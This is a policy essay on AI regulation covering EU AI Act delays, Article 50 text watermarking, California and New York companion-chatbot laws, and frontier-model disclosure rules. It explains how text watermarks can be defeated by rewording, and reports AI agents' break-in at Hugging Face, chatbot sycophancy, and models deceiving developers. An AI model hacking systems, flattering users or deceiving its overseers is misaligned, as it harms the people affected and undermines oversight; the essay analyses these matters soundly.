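In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in an open letter. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause but proposed one four months later. It's hard to know how much the letter mattered, because the standards were missing and the Commission had its own reasons for wanting lighter rules. Still, a legislature that wanted the duties to start on time could have paid for more staff and issued its own guidance sooner.

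The same institutions, in the same regulation, gave companies about four months to comply with the ban on sexual images, a new rule about a recent technology. New York gave chatbot companies nine weeks. Legislators seem able to keep up with technology when a duty is easy to describe and hardly anyone will defend the conduct. The high-risk duties are complicated and expensive, and many of the companies they cover had years to object.

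Premise 3 is therefore right about compute thresholds and the first draft of the AI Act, but it's a poor explanation for the longest delays in Europe and for all of what happened in Colorado. If AI moved too fast for any legislature, there would be little point in trying to write better rules, but governments know how to fix missing standards and understaffed regulators if they want to.

### Rules that age better

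The usual advice is to write technology-neutral rules, which name a harm or a duty but not the technology. This sometimes works. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, became widespread after legislators had finished the AI Act, which doesn't mention them as a category. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the Commission's help desk considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model broad enough to cover them.

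The ban on sexual images uses a similar technique. It covers systems intended to produce such images, but also any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if its maker hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The preamble lists precautions such as filters and refusal training, and makes adequacy depend partly on the state of the art. Companies will therefore have to adopt better safeguards as they appear, even if the law doesn't change.

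Bennett Moses doubts that drafting alone can keep rules up to date. Careful wording can treat existing technologies fairly, but drafters can't foresee every later invention, and wording vague enough to cover any invention may not make clear what anyone has to do. She thinks it matters more to have agencies, courts and law-reform bodies that keep adjusting the rules. Vague duties also let companies decide for themselves what the law requires, as American employers did with civil-rights law.

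The simplest way to keep numbers such as compute thresholds up to date is to let officials change them without a new statute. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes, the AI Act lets the Commission revise its threshold and add new benchmarks through "delegated acts". Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but they don't have to negotiate and pass it like a statute. California's SB 53 is more cautious. A state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to make them, but this process, like the EU's, helps only if officials use it.

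A threshold could also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering models within a certain distance of the largest training run so far captures a fairly steady number of new models each year. But a company might not know whether the rule covered its model until it knew what its competitors had trained. The rule could also stop covering a model that was still dangerous because another company had built a bigger one.

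Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI law, this could mean a short statute with an expiry date, or a duty that a regulator can suspend. But such rules are also easy to weaken, and the companies they bind will always have a reason to ask for weaker ones.

### Watermarks: a rule that changed products

Article 50 of the AI Act is a good test of whether a slow law can still have an effect. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their systems' output, including text, in a way that other software can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The Commission published its guidelines late, on 20 July, thirteen days before the first deadline. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that under these guidelines a company complies only if both marking and detection work.

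A text watermark works through the model's choice of words, without adding hidden characters. In a simple version, a secret key and the two previous tokens determine which half of the possible next tokens is favoured. When several words would do, the model is slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens.

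Suppose a passage is 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words. If a person wrote it, about 100 tokens will be favoured by chance, and there is about a 1% chance that 117 or more will be. If a model wrote it and chose favoured tokens 61% of the time, about 122 will be favoured. A detector that flags any passage with at least 117 favoured tokens would catch just under 80% of the model's passages.

If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, each token has a 42% chance (0.75³) of still counting as evidence, because it and the two before it must all be unchanged. The expected number of favoured tokens drops to about 109, and the detector catches only about 15% of the passages.

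The methods companies actually use differ from this one, but OpenAI's results are much the same. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

The rule changed what companies build. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the marks as part of the company's commitments under the EU's code of practice on marking such content. Anthropic has added them to new models and many older ones, and applies them worldwide. OpenAI is perhaps better evidence, because it had long been reluctant to watermark text. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but held it back, partly because nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed said watermarking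 would make them use ChatGPT less. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering watermarks to developers who want them, and said it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks.

Google watermarked Gemini's text before the duty applied, so some of this might have happened anyway. But it's hard to explain OpenAI's change of mind, or its decision to start with the EU, without the AI Act. Premise 4, which says that AI rules don't change what firms do, is false for Article 50.

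The watermarks are supposed to help people recognise synthetic content and to make disinformation less effective, but they may not achieve much. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The company has an interest in saying so, but its detection figures support the claim.

Some critics worry that the marks will make AI writing worse, since they influence the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told the news site Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens. A bigger problem seems to be that the marks can mislead people about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who writes a statement and asks Claude to tidy it up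 may get back a document with an AI mark. Anthropic warns that a mark doesn't identify the original author and that a text without one may still be AI-written.

A detector's reliability also depends on the text it checks. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages, 100 of which students copied straight from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's figures, the detector would flag 80 of those and about 9 of the other 900, so roughly nine in ten flags would be right. If the students had changed a quarter of the words in each copied passage, the detector would flag 17 of them and the same 9 innocent ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

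Most readers can't check a text for a watermark because Anthropic currently limits its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and some business customers. Wider access would help readers, but it would also let people edit a watermarked text until the detector no longer found the watermark.

Watermarks may still be useful against people who don't bother to hide what they are doing. A website with access to the detectors could fairly easily catch someone posting thousands of unedited AI-written product reviews. But a serious propagandist can reword the text or run a downloadable model with the watermark switched off. People with nothing to hide, such as a press officer who only wanted help with grammar, are the most likely to leave the watermark in place.

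## State laws on companion chatbots

Laws about children and chatbots fit the description of a moral panic better than most AI laws do, and hardly any legislators openly oppose them. The California Senate passed a version of SB 1119, the later of the state's two companion-chatbot laws, by 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, six days before she stood for re-election.

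Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* reports that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for under-18s and require age checks, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The CHATBOT Act would instead rely mainly on parents, who could set time limits and privacy settings. The House has put other chatbot bills into a package called the KIDS Act. These were all still proposals when Ambrose surveyed them in August, and in late October Levy described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

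### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because the definition depends on what the chatbot is capable of, a company can't escape the law by saying it never designed its chatbot to be a friend. Eichen and Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

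If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that the chatbot is a machine. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and publish details of the protocol. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual suggestions.

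The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier, stronger version of the bill, which required companies to undergo regular independent audits with public summaries and to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide with users. The final law requires neither. From July 2027 companies must report how many times they referred someone to a crisis line, but the public won't learn how often the chatbots themselves brought up suicide.

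SB 243 does only moderately well on the five tests. It required little change from Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Character.AI had already announced crisis-line pop-ups, a clearer notice that its characters aren't real, and a reminder after an hour, which is stricter than the law's interval of three hours. The law would require more change from companies that had done less. Its duties to minors also apply only if a company knows a user's age, which gives the company a reason not to ask.

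Anyone can see whether a chatbot displays the notices, and a parent or journalist can test its crisis responses. An injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, but it would be hard to show that a missing reminder injured anyone. After a death, actual damages could far exceed $1,000, though the family could usually sue under older law too.

### California's second law

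SB 1119 fixes some of these weaknesses. A company must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rules are looser from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. The law also brings back independent audits. The audit reports stay confidential, but according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

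Under the California statute, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The company must tell a parent, where practicable, if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. News reports made this provision sound stricter than it is. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

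SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special duties to minors, but most of its own duties don't start until 1 July. Read literally, the statutes require neither break reminders nor measures against sexual content for children during those six months. Companies could remove these features in that period, though they probably won't.

OpenAI supported SB 1119, possibly because the law requires little of a company that already had parental controls and software that estimates users' ages. OpenAI may also have preferred this law to a stricter one, or expected audits to be harder on smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the law is more than symbolic because it requires time limits and audits.

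### New York's twelve barred features

New York's first companion law, from 2025, applies to chatbots that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. A company could presumably avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, much as employers in New York City can avoid the hiring law by giving a tool's score less weight.

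The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ChatGPT and Claude seem to fit this definition easily. The bill exempts chatbots for customer service and for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they can't respond on other topics. A homework helper that will also discuss a quarrel with a friend is therefore covered. The only other exemption is for a business's internal use.

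The law bars twelve kinds of feature for minors:

- **Seeming human:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship or authority over the user; giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its being a machine.
- **Keeping a child attached:** flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's feelings; using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; putting engagement above safety.
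- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit material.
- **Other simulated companionship or deception** that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

A company may offer these features only to users it has checked are adults, and it can't just take a user's word that they are over 18. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, report that companies must verify ages, but a company can skip the checks if it removes the barred features for everyone.

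*New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the governor's press release didn't mention flattery, personal opinions or engagement. Murray Edelman expected the most publicised provisions to have the least effect, and that may be partly true here. Most large companies already try to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide, but removing opinions and memory would noticeably change the product.

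S9051B therefore passes the first test, which is whether a rule requires a change in conduct. It also does well on the second, since a parent can spot a breach by reading a conversation. Only the attorney general can enforce it, because the bill no longer includes the right to sue that business groups opposed in an earlier draft. However, the attorney general's office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so the office should be keener to enforce it than New York City's consumer department was to enforce the hiring law.

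The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the total here also depends on how a court counts violations. A company that offers a barred feature to 100,000 teenagers in New York could owe up to $25,000 if the court counts one violation, or up to $2.5 billion if it counts one per teenager. The second reading has some support in the text, which makes it unlawful to provide such features "to a covered user". A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to $2.5 billion, but even a 1% chance of paying 1% of that amount is an expected penalty of $250,000, ten times the maximum under the first reading.

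The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave the date as 1 June. It also notes that the governor filed an approval memo, which may affect the date. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that legislators will amend them the following year, so the text could still change.

### Is "I'm proud of you" flattery?

The Future of Privacy Forum uses a hypothetical chatbot reply as an example of the law's vagueness, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). A 15-year-old tells the chatbot that other pupils are bullying her and that she has never told anyone, and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that."

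S9051B doesn't define flattery, which ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. The reply probably isn't flattery in that sense. Telling someone about bullying is hard, so praising her for it isn't excessive. Sincerity is little help as a test, because it's unclear whether a chatbot can be sincere.

"I'm proud" may well be illegal anyway, because it suggests that the chatbot feels pride, and the law bars outputs suggesting that it experiences human emotions. People are also usually proud of someone they have a relationship with, such as a daughter or a pupil, so the reply arguably implies a relationship. The company could avoid both problems with "It takes courage to tell someone about this", which is still kind and probably legal. "You're the bravest person I've ever talked to" would be flattery on almost any reading.

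California's rule is easier to apply. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The rewritten reply clearly meets this standard, and one bad reply wouldn't put a company in breach if its precautions were reasonable. New York's law, by contrast, applies to features that produce a barred output "at any point" in a conversation. Its legislators also broadened the wording from outputs that "prioritize" flattery, as Ambrose quotes the original bill, to any that "engage in" it.

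That is a demanding standard for software that sometimes gets things wrong. Ambrose cites Anthropic research that found 9% of its chatbot's replies sycophantic. If each reply had an independent 9% chance of being sycophantic, about 85% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one (1 − 0.91²⁰). Such replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share of conversations would be lower. But no company with millions of users could prevent every sycophantic reply.

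A cautious company might therefore remove all praise from its teenage version. That would be a large change in conduct, and possibly a bad one, since a child who gets a cold reply may be less willing to keep talking. The attorney general could reduce the risk by issuing rules with examples. Without them, as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy, it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

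The memory provision is clearer and harder to defend. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot could say that the bar contains peanuts, but it appears to be illegal for it to use what the child said about her allergy. The same would apply if a child disclosed suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked an ambiguous question on Wednesday. SB 1119 avoids this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory.

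### What companies changed, and when

Companies have made large changes for minors since 2024, most of them before any companion-chatbot law applied.

| Date | Company | Change | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line pop-ups, clearer notices, hourly reminder | Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sued the same week |
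| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls for ChatGPT | Adam Raine's parents sued in August |
| October 2025 | Meta | New limits on teenagers' use of AI characters announced | Reuters exposed Meta's lax chatbot guidelines in August; SB 243 signed four days earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry, SB 243 signed, GUARD Act introduced |
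| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages | Promised the previous September; SB 243 in force from 1 January |

Lawsuits and publicity preceded the changes in the three earliest cases, sometimes by only days. This doesn't prove that they caused the changes, because a company may work on a feature for months and announce it when it needs good publicity. SB 243 had also been before the legislature since early 2025, so companies could anticipate it.

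SB 243 can't be the legal reason for the largest change, Character.AI's exclusion of minors. The law doesn't require any company to exclude them, and Character.AI did so five weeks before it took effect. The threat of a ban may have mattered more. California's governor had just vetoed AB 1064, which Ambrose describes as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, and senators introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced the change.

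Premise 4, the claim that AI rules don't change what firms do, therefore looks strong for SB 243 and the best-known companies, but it may be weaker for obscure ones. Families and journalists had mostly put pressure on famous chatbots, while SB 243 also covers small apps that had attracted no attention. A study could test this by comparing how these small apps responded to suicidal users before and after January 2026.

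The effects of New York's law should be easier to study because it applies only to people who are physically in the state. If ChatGPT stops using health information from earlier sessions for teenagers in New York but not for those in New Jersey, it will be hard to attribute the change to anything but the law. The cause will be harder to establish if OpenAI changes ChatGPT everywhere at once.

### Lessons from social media

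Ambrose mainly objects that legislators are reusing measures that failed on social media, such as age checks, bans, time limits and warning labels. After Australia banned younger teenagers from social media, one study found that about two thirds of underage users still had access. Children can get round time limits by opening a second account or borrowing a parent's. Most people ignore warning labels, and Ambrose says that requiring them "shows concern while not actually providing any meaningful protection", which is almost word for word the charge of symbolic legislation.

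The charge of symbolic reassurance is fair for SB 243's three-hour reminder, which a teenager can dismiss with a tap, but less convincing for other measures. If two thirds of underage Australians kept their access, a third apparently lost it, which is a large effect for a new law. California's time limits are defaults that parents can change, so they are close to the parental controls Ambrose recommends.

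Ambrose also defends sycophancy, citing research that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad. The research shows that companies would lose something by removing sycophancy, but it also suggests that competition won't solve the problem, and it is hardly a reason to leave the choice to a 13-year-old. Ambrose's better suggestion is to let parents decide how agreeable their child's chatbot should be, which New York's law doesn't allow.

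### Age checks, privacy and free speech

A company can't treat children differently unless it can tell which users are children, and most ways of finding out affect adults too. Checking identity documents is accurate, but it excludes adults who have none and ends anonymity for the rest. Losing anonymity matters a great deal to people who ask chatbots about their health or sexuality. Estimating age from a face or from patterns of use is less intrusive but less accurate.

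Yoti, a company that sells face-based age estimation, reports a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to Ambrose. That figure does not cover errors with adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. Software that recognised 99.3% of the minors would flag 99,300 of them. If it also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, it would flag 45,000 adults, nearly a third of everyone flagged. Those adults would have to prove their age another way or use the child's version.

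New York limits the damage to privacy by requiring companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it. California's approach is less intrusive for app users. Under a separate state law, a phone's operating system asks for the user's age at set-up and passes only an age bracket to the app. This is close to the device setting that Ambrose favours, though Ambrose's would be optional for parents. People who use a chatbot through a web browser may still face more intrusive checks.

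The free-speech objection is that these laws restrict what people can read and hear. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B is vague enough to raise First Amendment problems and could lead companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, which suggests that courts may resist a ban on chatbots giving opinions to teenagers. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a lot of sexual material, so the ban on sexually explicit chats with minors looks more likely to survive a court challenge than the ban on personal opinions. S9051B has a severability clause, so a court could strike out one feature and leave the rest in force.

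### The case for acting early

Supporters of these laws draw a different lesson from social media, which is that a generation can grow up while legislators wait for researchers to agree on the harm. The US Surgeon General called for warning labels on social media in 2024, some twenty years after Facebook began, and California did not pass its law against addictive features for under-16s until 2026. By then companies had built their businesses around features such as infinite scroll, and researchers were still arguing about how much harm those features did.

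Chatbots are also spreading quickly. Yanes cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had ever used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. In a RAND study, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in a California State Senate press release that what happened to Adam Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning".

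A single case can show how a harm happens but not how common it is, and a company can often fix the cause cheaply before anyone knows how many people are affected. This is a good argument for crisis protocols, which cost little and are easy to revise. It's a weaker argument for age checks, which affect every adult user, and for New York's memory rule, which could itself put children at risk.

Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse applies here too. California lets parents change the default settings for their own child. New York's attorney general can add to the list of twelve features, but S9051B doesn't expressly let anyone remove one without new legislation.

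## Disclosure laws for the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mostly set out what companies must write down and who gets to see it, whereas New York's chatbot law restricts what their products may do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models all address rare disasters, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Outsiders can't watch a company test for such dangers, so they depend on what it reports.

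### What companies must publish and report

SB 53 covers companies that train models above a compute threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

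Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to ZwillGen. The firm describes these incidents as behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control, but the statute's definition is narrower. A loss of control that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and did so outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

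SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with the summaries that large developers must send the state about the risks of models they use internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

The RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that companies will have only 72 hours to disclose an incident.

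The EU's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Every company that offers one must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. For models that pose systemic risk, the company must also test for and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, and usually have to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties in the AI Act apply to all five companies, whether or not they signed.

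| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU duties for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | Same | Any revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | Own protections | General state employment law | General EU whistleblower law |
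| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | 0.008% | 0.02% | 3% |

### Forty minutes of revenue

The last row assumes that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, as news organisations reported. At that rate, it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. The largest fine in New York would equal about two hours of its revenue, and the largest in the EU about eleven days.

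New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

Suppose a new model would raise such a company's revenue by 5%, and the company's framework calls for tests that would take another week. The delay would cost

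0.05 × $13 billion / 52 = $12.5 million.

Even if California was certain to catch the company skipping the tests, the company would be $11.5 million better off after paying one maximum fine. Under the EU's maximum fine of $390 million, skipping the tests would save money on average only if the chance of a full fine was below about 3%.

This calculation may understate how much California's law deters companies. A court might find several violations, for example if the company also published a false report about the tests. The company might also lose customers and employees. But unless something besides the fine deters the company, SB 53 does poorly on the fourth of the five tests, which compares the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the rule.

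### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53.

That office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November, and Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. But the suit's claims of deception and public nuisance,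 reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), come from much older law.

California won't publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether any company has reported one.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group said that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework.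 But the law also let OpenAI write that framework itself, so the company could defend itself by appealing to what it had meant.

### Old practice, new statute

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024, long before the law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing. The California State Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, while several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted changes.

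The requirement to have a framework changed little for these companies. SB 53's deadlines for incident reports, confidential summaries for the state and whistleblower rules required more change. The EU's requirement to summarize training data probably brought the biggest change, since most leading companies had become very secretive about their data.

The usual reply is that companies don't always keep voluntary promises. Google had promised to report on the safety of its most capable models, but it published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. California's SB 53 now requires a report by the day of release. A company under pressure from competitors might also drop a voluntary policy, but it can't legally operate in California without one.

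This is a good argument for making companies publish a framework, but it has less bearing on what the framework contains. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. SB 53 could make a company explain such a change, but it couldn't stop the company from making it.

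Companies can also leave their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

### Anthropic's August risk report

That older policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since a company whose models improve much faster has less time to notice and fix dangers. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

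In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but then said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

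In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR staff who studied the question concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

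Readers can't check this judgement properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient reason for Anthropic to give.

It would be hard to show that Anthropic's public statement broke SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, but excuses those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A central estimate just below two supports "not yet", even though Anthropic's public answer was more confident than the one in its private report. Missing a threshold in a voluntary policy wouldn't necessarily breach the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California either.

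SB 53 also did little to expose the problem, because it doesn't require outside review. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law only makes companies disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. METR saw the private report because Anthropic let it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, published in October, but didn't use it.

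An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a staff survey and for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing more than it had to. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of these reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have withheld. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop, and a less open competitor could comply with SB 53 while revealing much less.

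Anthropic made its clearest admission in the documents for its stock-market listing. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A 1933 law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such documents. METR's findings came out the same week as the first statement, so it's hard to say how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed to the admission. Still, Anthropic was more direct with investors than it had been with the public in August.

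### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

The federal government's approach to frontier models in 2026 was formally voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a framework for testing models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a government review of up to 30 days that focuses on hacking ability and other national-security concerns. The order includes an express statement that it does not create a licensing requirement.

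A writer for Just Security, an online law journal, thought that the order provided much of what a compulsory system would need, including a benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, but that the administration had undermined it by making it voluntary. In May, Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

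Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. The letter told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality in real time. The restriction covered foreign nationals in the United States because American export law treats giving them controlled technology there as an export.

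The administration said it imposed the controls because Anthropic had responded badly to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government lifted them nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

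The government used export controls, an old power that hardly anyone had associated with chatbots, to take two products off the market in days, while under the new order it couldn't require a company to do anything. The maximum criminal fine for breaking export controls is $1 million per violation, the same figure as in SB 53, so the size of the fine doesn't explain the difference. But individuals who break export controls can also go to prison for up to 20 years, and the letter required one named company to do one specific thing immediately. A company has far less room to interpret an instruction like that than a safety framework it wrote for itself.

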